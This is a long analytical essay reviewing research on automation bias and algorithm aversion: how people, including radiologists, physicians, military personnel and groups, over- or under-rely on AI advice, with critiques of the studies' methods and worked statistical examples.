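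*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of research on human judgement in general, suggests why accountability could both cause deference and reduce it. People think most carefully when they know in advance that they must explain their decision to someone whose opinion they don't know, and who cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. If they know what that person wants to hear, they tend to go along with it.

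A manager who asks for reasons only when an employee overrides the software shows her which answer he prefers. He could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether she agreed with the software or not. The burden k of giving reasons would then no longer favour agreement, and she would have to be ready to defend following the software as well as overriding it. If he also blamed her equally for wrongly following the software and wrongly overriding it, she would have no reason to approve a decision she thought was probably wrong, though she would still approve wrong decisions she believed were right.

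## Do people rely on AI too much or too little?

The four explanations all cover why people defer to AI. People also reject algorithms that perform better than they do, and other researchers have asked why.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people in a laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read data on real applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each had been compared with their classmates. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus of $1 for each of ten forecasts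 that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

In all four studies that varied what people saw, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Yet the model beat people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they made forecasts about the business students, and almost twice as large when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The 741 participants who saw both the human forecasts and the model's were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People who saw only their own mistakes did not become significantly less confident in themselves.

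Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. People followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This was true when they made numerical estimates about an image, and when they predicted how popular songs would be or how attractive one person would find another.

### What may reconcile the two findings

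Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also favoured the algorithm at first. In the first study, those who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 and in themselves at 2.70. Participants lost this preference only if they saw the model make mistakes, so algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion may be the same attitude before and after people see an algorithm fail.

Reliance on an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is one's own judgement or someone else's. Logg and colleagues found that algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another adviser's. In the last of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants chose between the model and a stranger. They bet on the model more often than participants in the first study, who had chosen between the model and themselves. Even then, seeing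 the model's mistakes made people less likely to choose it.

Some of the conflict may come from the way researchers ask the question. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one source for all their forecasts, whereas someone who receives advice can usually move part of the way towards it. A person who gives an algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.4 and another person's estimate a weight of 0.3 shows algorithm appreciation. But if she has to choose between the algorithm's estimate and her own, she will probably keep her own, since she gives it more weight, and so appear averse to algorithms.

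Whether people prefer an algorithm's advice depends less on the type of task than one might expect. They preferred it even about romantic attraction. In medicine, people preferred a human provider when the human and the AI had equally good records, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) show this in a comment on experiments by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), who had reported that people always prefer the human. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings were about equally divided. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, though many others did not.

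How hard a task feels may affect reliance on AI more than the task's subject does. In Dietvorst and colleagues' second study, some participants earned money if their forecasts came within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to come within 5. The task was the same, but participants with the easier target felt more confident in their own ability and chose the model less often. Bogert and colleagues similarly found that people relied more on an algorithm as problems became harder.

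### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Military crews have made fatal mistakes both by trusting automation and by rejecting it. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to faults in the automated identification system and partly to a practice of leaving it on its automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

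Horowitz and Kahn tested this kind of decision with 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. They decided at random whether each suggestion was right.

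Respondents changed their answers after 23% of the suggestions. If the suggestions were right half the time, about half would have agreed with the respondent's first answer and given no reason to change it. Respondents could therefore have switched as many as 46% of the times a suggestion disagreed with their first answer.

Participants followed the human adviser more often than the AI when both were well tested, but followed the AI more often when both were still in testing, so they had no general preference for people or machines. Those who had identified none of five practice aircraft changed their answers after more than 25% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for those who had identified all five.

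Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in whether people's background in AI affected their reliance. They measured how much respondents had heard about AI, how well they answered two factual questions about it, and their experience of programming and using AI applications. On each measure, people in the middle were the most likely to switch:

| Measure | Switching at the lowest level | Highest rate of switching | Switching at the highest level |
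|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In this interpretation, beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge rely on it about as much as they should.

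The switching rates alone don't support the last step, because they combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones. A person who switches after 16% of suggestions may have rejected bad advice, good advice or both. The 16% is also an estimate from a fitted curve, at a level few respondents reached. Three quarters of them scored below about 0.31 on a combined index that ran to almost 0.9.

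A separate analysis gives better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people choose when to follow its advice. Among respondents who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, instead of introducing one, was higher for those with more background in AI, rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Even so, the experiment cannot show that respondents relied on AI too much. They averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five during practice, little better than guessing, and they could not have known that the suggestions were right only at random. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow an adviser with "extensive testing and training".

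### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They report switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in the text, but 14% and 23% in the summary tables. In both pairs of figures, the cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public.

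The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched after 8.5% of suggestions from well-tested advisers and 4.6% of suggestions from those still in testing. The public switched at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

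These figures probably understate the difference, because people who had already made the same mistake as the AI could not switch to its answer. During practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If both groups were about as accurate in the easier rounds as they had been in practice, the cadets gave up roughly 11% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public roughly 35%.

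Kahn and colleagues also report that "algorithm aversion" was equally common in both groups (44.4% and 45.1%), and conclude that the cadets were just as reluctant to follow good advice. This doesn't follow, because judging by the number of rounds they analysed, they seem to have counted everyone who kept their answer after receiving correct advice, including people who had been right from the start. If the AI was right half the time, a person who identified every aircraft correctly without help would score about 50% for aversion.

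Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the statistical model accounted for group. That result does not fit well with the curve in the earlier study. The public had also answered three years earlier and came from nine countries, so the groups differed in more than military training.

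### Whether unmotivated participants explain the bias

Many experiments on AI advice use people who have little reason to care about the decision. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) suggests that this accounts for much of the automation bias researchers report. The survey reviews studies of explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons or evidence for their recommendations. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not.

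Five of the studies that found bias recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers judged matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two other studies used experts but gave them unfamiliar tasks, such as asking medical students to label articles by topic. The remaining studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that suited them. The counts for the studies that found bias are approximate, because Ziadeh and Knoche's list of nine includes one study twice, while their subgroups add up to ten and include two studies not on the list.

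Ziadeh and Knoche argue that unmotivated participants do the minimum and accept whatever the AI recommends. But the experts also knew more about their subjects, and most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something they can verify now. Counting the results of so few studies can't separate these causes, and it means treating a small study that failed to detect a bias as evidence that there was none.

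People working online for small payments don't always defer to AI. Dietvorst and colleagues recruited two of their samples from Mechanical Turk, and these participants also became less willing to use the model after seeing it make mistakes. The online participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment mostly kept their own answers. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the chatbot's errors reduced accuracy by about the same proportion whether or not participants received a bonus and feedback. Low motivation therefore seems to be one of several causes of over-reliance.

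### Reviewing default judgments

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026) used a more realistic task. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which lets the creditor win without a trial. Court staff should first check that the creditor has met the legal requirements, but in Los Angeles they have about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

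Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that reads the case files and recommends whether each of seven requirements is satisfied. It cites the passages each recommendation is based on, so a reviewer can check it without searching through some 55 pages. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case.

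Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. They gained most on requirements that involved searching for a fact, such as the date of the last payment, where accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. Students caught most of the assistant's errors but accepted some that students without it had avoided. These losses were smaller than the gains from accepting its correct recommendations.

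The same students must also have rejected some good advice. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant was right in about 93 of every 100 decisions, and the students who used it were right in about 94. If they caught at least four of its seven errors per 100 decisions, they would have scored at least 97 by also accepting all its right answers. So they must have wrongly overruled it about three times in every 100 decisions, while accepting up to three of its errors. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often they made each kind of mistake.

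Worledge and colleagues estimated over-reliance by comparing students who had the assistant with other students who reviewed the same cases. This shows the overall effect but not how often an individual abandoned a right answer, because the study did not record what students with the assistant would have answered alone. The students also had more time than court staff and used the assistant for only one session, so they had little chance to grow complacent.

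### Which error costs more

A person can rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. She may accept a wrong answer when she feels unsure and reject a right one when she feels confident. The fictional doctor with a RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.5 made both errors. Both the person and the AI affect which error does more damage.

Suppose an insurance assessor is right in 80% of cases. When she is wrong and the AI is right, she accepts its answer 70% of the time. When she is right and the AI is wrong, she keeps her answer half the time. If her errors and the AI's are independent, she will lose this many right answers in every 1,000 cases:

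| Accuracy of the AI | Lost by rejecting right advice | Lost by accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57 | 20 |
| 70% | 42 | 120 |

She treats disagreements in exactly the same way with both AIs, but her main problem is relying too little on the better one and too much on the worse one. In practice, she might change her habits as she learned how good each AI was.

Researchers often make the AI wrong about half the time, as Shaw and Nave did, so that they can observe many errors. Such experiments can show how often people accept wrong advice, but not whether over-reliance will be the larger problem at work, because the researchers chose how often it could occur. The assistant in the default-judgment study was usually right, which helps explain why its users gained more than they lost.

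To find out whether staff in a particular workplace rely on AI too much or too little, researchers would have to test the AI they use on a representative sample of its cases. Staff would record their own answer before seeing the AI's, and independent reviewers would establish the right one. Researchers could then count how often staff gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and how often they kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. They could weight each error by the harm it causes, since a wrongful judgment against a debtor may be worse than a delay for a creditor. Recording a first answer might make staff more careful than usual. To check, researchers could ask for one in only a random selection of cases and see whether the final answers are worse in the rest.

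Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. If court staff record their own answers in some cases before seeing the assistant's, the study could show whether reviewers still catch most of the assistant's errors after months of seeing it be right.

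## Do expertise and training protect professionals?

Professionals have an advantage over most participants in experiments on AI advice, because they can often tell from the case itself that the AI is wrong. Training might also protect them by teaching them how AI systems fail. Researchers have tested both ideas most directly in medicine, usually by giving doctors advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong.

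### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next for a patient. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

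| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions also misled the very experienced radiologists, though less than the others. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

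When the system's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rejected it and gave a wrong rating in about 20% of cases, and very experienced ones did so in about 18%. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced group gave the right rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced group. Their advantage therefore did not come from being more sceptical of everything the system suggested. The results suggest that they could tell from the images when to disagree, although a group of five is too small to give a precise estimate.

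The table compares ratings after right and wrong suggestions but includes none made without suggestions, so it can't show how many ratings would have been right if the radiologists hadn't seen a wrong suggestion. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and right suggestions raised it by 20. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered it by 20 points and right suggestions raised it by 40. Some of the difference between the groups may also be due to ordinary skill, since better radiologists would rate more mammograms correctly on their own.

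In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the ratings had no consequences for patients and that the system was wrong far more often than those in clinical use. If the radiologists responded the same way to a system that was right 95% of the time, the inexperienced group would rate about 77% of mammograms correctly and the very experienced group about 80%. The same calculation gives 62% and 71% at the error rate in the experiment's last 40 cases. Experience would therefore affect overall accuracy less with a better system. But Parasuraman and Manzey's model is a reason to expect that radiologists would check a more reliable system less carefully.

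Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study that did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The additional misses are omission errors, and they suggest that professionals may take the absence of a mark as evidence that no cancer is present. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

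Doctors can read an image correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate when they recommend care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* examined this among residents, doctors still training in their specialty. When residents had chosen the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate of the patient's risk, they still changed their care recommendation to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases. They chose the wrong category but made the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations. Experiments that record only the reading may therefore miss some of the deference that matters to patients. Since all the participants were residents, the result doesn't show whether senior doctors do the same.

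### Experienced doctors and good advice

Experience can also make people reject advice that would have helped them. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. When the AI's suggestion was right, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake, and experts were more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. Overall, examiners disregarded a right suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases.

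In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The qualified radiographers also trusted the AI less, which may have protected them from its errors but made them slower to accept its corrections. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites several studies to argue that junior doctors gain most from right AI advice and lose most from wrong advice. But emergency specialists in its own study also gained a lot, improving by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

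Physicians can fail to benefit even from an AI system that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions.

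### A trial with AI-trained physicians

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether wrong advice from a language model would mislead physicians trained to question it. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

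Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could use conventional resources and, if they chose, diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of them received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by a trained doctor. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

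Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed each participant's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

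The average includes three cases that were the same for both groups, so it understates the difference on the other three. If the groups did equally well on the shared cases, the physicians who received wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on the rest.

A 20-hour course did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the study could not show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 28 points on those cases, or they might have lost 50. To measure the effect of training, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some physicians to go without it. They later tested warning signals in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

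### Whether the bias is towards machines

In a critique of the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whoever supplies it. A physician who gets a wrong diagnosis from a referral letter or a senior colleague may also start from it and look for evidence that fits. The trial compared right and wrong advice from ChatGPT but did not vary the source. Physicians might have done just as badly with the same errors from a colleague. If so, the trial measured how advice in general affects physicians and did not isolate a bias towards machines.

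Another difficulty is that the comparison group received good advice, so some of the difference between the groups is the benefit of that advice. The trial cannot separate this benefit from the harm done by the errors. Suppose physicians score 85% on the three altered cases with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. If they would have scored 80% with no advice, the errors lowered their scores by 23 points. If they would have scored 60%, the errors lowered their scores by only 3 points, and the other 25 points are the benefit of good advice.

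An earlier experiment supports the objection about the source. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at such X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each case came with a diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

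Both groups made far more mistakes when the advice was wrong, and labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they were still misled when it was wrong. Professionals' stated opinions of AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

The same experiment compared specialists with less expert physicians:

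| Response to the wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong diagnosis every time | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Gave the right diagnosis every time | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Radiologists were more likely to resist the errors, but over a quarter of them never did. Radiologists with more years of experience diagnosed more accurately overall, but neither experience nor any other measured factor significantly predicted which physicians would follow wrong advice. Each person received only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real predictor. Some participants may also have failed on those two cases because the X-rays were hard, which the experiment couldn't rule out because everyone received advice.

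In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) compared physicians' diagnoses with and without AI advice. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the physicians could see them only in some. When the assistant was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in an estimated 55.8% of cases if they saw its suggestion and 38.8% if they didn't. The comparison suggests that many of the shared errors would have happened without the advice.

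About two thirds of the apparent deference would therefore have occurred without any advice, because the same cases misled both the physicians and the assistant. The remaining difference of 17 points could be due to chance (p = .09). The physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% when they could not. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

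To separate the harm of wrong advice from a bias towards machines, researchers could randomly assign physicians to four groups that diagnose the same cases. One group would receive no advice, and another would receive correct advice from an AI. The other two would read the same wrong advice, attributed to a colleague in one group and to an AI in the other. If the colleague group did worse than the group without advice, the difference would show how much harm wrong advice does when it comes from a person. If the group given the same wrong advice under an AI's name did worse still, the additional difference would show a bias towards machines. Gaube and colleagues compared the two labels but had no group without advice, while Cusacovich and colleagues had consultations without advice but no human adviser.

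The objection is more about the cause of the errors than the danger to patients. A chatbot's wrong diagnosis can do a patient just as much harm if the doctor would have believed a colleague too. But the cause matters when a hospital chooses a remedy. If physicians are too easily influenced by any diagnosis they read, a course about language models addresses only part of the problem, and they may need practice forming their own view of a case before they look at anyone else's.

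### How a number shifts an expert's estimate

A doctor who receives advice as a number can move partway towards it without accepting it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, 15 of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this estimate before they test a tumour's DNA, because a sample with too few tumour cells can produce a false negative. The researchers used 25% as the minimum.

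Each expert judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with predictions from a working AI. About half of the predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias separately, as cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% line, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or 7%. In 29 others, the AI was on the correct side and the expert moved there from the wrong one. So although the AI reduced the average error, experts who crossed the line to agree with it more often ended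 up on the wrong side.

The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with. It can't be compared with the mammography figures, which cover only cases with wrong suggestions. If the experts had initially been right and the AI wrong in 100 of the 560 estimates, for example, they would have given up their right answer in 38% of those cases.

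Rosbach and colleagues distinguish this from anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information one has already seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can pull people's estimates towards it. An expert can be anchored by an AI's estimate without believing it. She may think it is far too high and still raise her own.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts an expert's second estimate from her first one and the AI's prediction. Apart from a constant, the result was:

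Second estimate = 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's prediction

Suppose a sample contains 18% tumour cells. An expert estimates 20%, and the AI predicts 40%. The formula gives a revised estimate of 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29%. The expert has moved less than halfway towards the AI, but her estimate is now above the 25% threshold, so the laboratory may test a sample that it should have rejected, just as if she had accepted the AI's answer outright.

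| Estimates | Weight of first estimate | Weight of AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the expert | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

A weight of 0.44 is close to the 0.5 that suits two equally good, independent estimates, so it is not in itself a sign of bias. The last two rows show that the experts gave good predictions more than twice the weight of bad ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they still moved towards predictions that were worse than their own estimates.

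The weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because two weeks passed between the estimates and no group judged the images twice without the AI. An expert who looks at an image again will often give a different answer. If her first estimate was unusually bad, her second is likely to be closer to the truth, and therefore to an accurate AI prediction, even if she ignores it. Some of the 38 overturned answers may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since experts are known to disagree widely on this task.

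Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases under the time limit and 19 without it. The errors were larger under the limit (27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4), but this difference could be due to chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely. There is stronger evidence that experts relied more on the AI's estimates under the limit. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = .017), on a scale from 0 for ignoring the estimate to 1 for adopting it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, people followed about the same share of a chatbot's wrong answers whether or not they were in a hurry. Small shifts that show up in numerical estimates may not show up when people accept or reject a whole answer. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many samples to examine, not because of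 a countdown.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The researchers divided experience into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15, and the reliance score fell by 0.06 with each band. That implies a gap of about 0.18 between the top and bottom bands, although only two participants were in the bottom one. Experts who felt more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, perhaps because its agreement reassured them. Lower reliance was not necessarily better, because the score counts reliance on good and bad predictions alike.

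### What experience and training change

Experience seems to help most when a case contains evidence that an expert can read and a novice cannot. That would explain why the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating more often after a wrong suggestion without rejecting more of the right suggestions. When the evidence is ambiguous, a senior doctor has less basis for disputing the AI's answer. Her greater confidence may then lead her to reject advice whether it is right or wrong, as some of the experts on Barrett's oesophagus seem to have done. A hospital can't assume that its most senior doctors will supervise an AI best, so it would have to test whether they reject the AI's errors more often than its correct answers.

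Experience may also protect people less once they depend on an AI every day. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancerous. Their hospitals introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots. In colonoscopies without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the hospitals introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have become less vigilant, but the patients may also have differed between the two periods, because the researchers did not assign them at random. If the doctors did get worse at finding growths, doctors who use an AI routinely could lose some of the skill they need to catch its errors.

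Training in AI changes what people expect from the system but doesn't make them better at reading a scan. The lesson in Skitka's experiment suggests that a change in expectations can help, but it doesn't help a physician identify which of the six diagnoses in front of her is wrong.

A doctor would gain more from learning where a particular system fails, such as in patients with a rare disease. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* finds that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. She could therefore use a system for years and see many of its mistakes without learning when to doubt it.

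## What AI advice does to disagreement in groups

When a doctor misses an AI's mistake, a colleague may notice it. This is one reason hospitals, courts and companies leave many important decisions to groups. But the colleague can help only if she speaks up and the others listen, and groups often discourage both, even without an AI.

### Why people in groups keep quiet

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others had the same length. People working alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. Asch then placed each participant in a group of actors. In 12 of 18 rounds, the actors all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant's turn. Participants repeated the wrong answer in about 37% of those rounds, although about a quarter of participants never did. Afterwards, some said they had thought the group must be right, while others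 said they had known it was wrong but didn't want to stand out.

When one of the actors gave the right answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. Conformity also fell when the actor gave a different wrong answer from the majority, so part of the effect came from having someone else disagree, whether or not that person was right. Participants also conformed much less when they could write their answers privately.

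People may also keep quiet because they misjudge how many others agree with them. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this a "spiral of silence" in 1974. Suppose four of a committee's ten members oppose a plan, and two of them say nothing because they expect to be isolated. The other two now seem outnumbered eight to two, so at the next meeting they may say nothing either. Reviews of later surveys found that people who feel outnumbered are less willing to speak, but that the average effect is small.

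A group can also miss what one member knows even when nobody is afraid to speak. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues asked groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. If each favourable fact counts as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1, Eldoron scores 6 and its nearest rival, Myloria, scores 2. But each member received only some of the facts, and those facts favoured Myloria, with 3 points to Eldoron's 1 or 2. A group could find the best city only by combining what its members knew.

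Most groups fail at tasks that depend on facts only some members know. They spend their time on facts everyone already has, and members mention facts that support the choice they came in with. According to *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025), people also rely more on information when others can confirm it. Someone who alone knows a decisive fact therefore has trouble getting the group to use it, even after she has mentioned it.

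### How an AI could add to the silence

An AI's recommendation can strengthen one side of a disagreement. Suppose three members of a hiring panel prefer one candidate, two prefer another, and the panel's software ranks the first candidate higher. The two may now feel that they face four opinions, one of them from a better judge than anyone on the panel. If the software had agreed with the two instead, it might have encouraged them as the ally did in Asch's experiments. But software may not have this effect, because Asch's ally was a person who shared the embarrassment of standing out.

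An AI can also give a group a consensus before its members have tried to reach one. If the panel opens its meeting with the software's ranking, it starts with a proposal that nobody had to defend, and anyone who prefers another candidate has to argue against it. AI summaries can have a similar effect. According to Adobe Research's *TeamFusion*, most AI tools compress several viewpoints into a single summary, which is easier to read but leaves out the disagreements and the reasons for them. Adobe Research makes this criticism while presenting its own experimental system, which is meant to do better.

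Finally, an AI can lead all the members to make the same mistake. If the five panellists each ask the same chatbot about the candidates the night before, they may arrive already in agreement, with no dissent left to silence. They will think they have five independent opinions when they have something closer to one.

### A vote among five people

A simple vote shows how much a group can lose this way. Suppose five people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that such a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, as long as each member is right more than half the time.

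Now the group gets an AI that is right 80% of the time. The AI is more accurate than any single member but less accurate than the group's majority vote. If all five members defer to it, each becomes 10 percentage points more accurate, but the group's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 80%.

The group does better if it counts the AI as a sixth voter with the right weight. For a voter who is right with probability p, the best weight is the log-odds:

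Weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

This gives a weight of 1.39 for the AI and 0.85 for each person, so the AI's vote should count as about 1.6 human votes. That is enough to overturn a 3–2 majority but not a 4–1 majority.

| Vote among the five people | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
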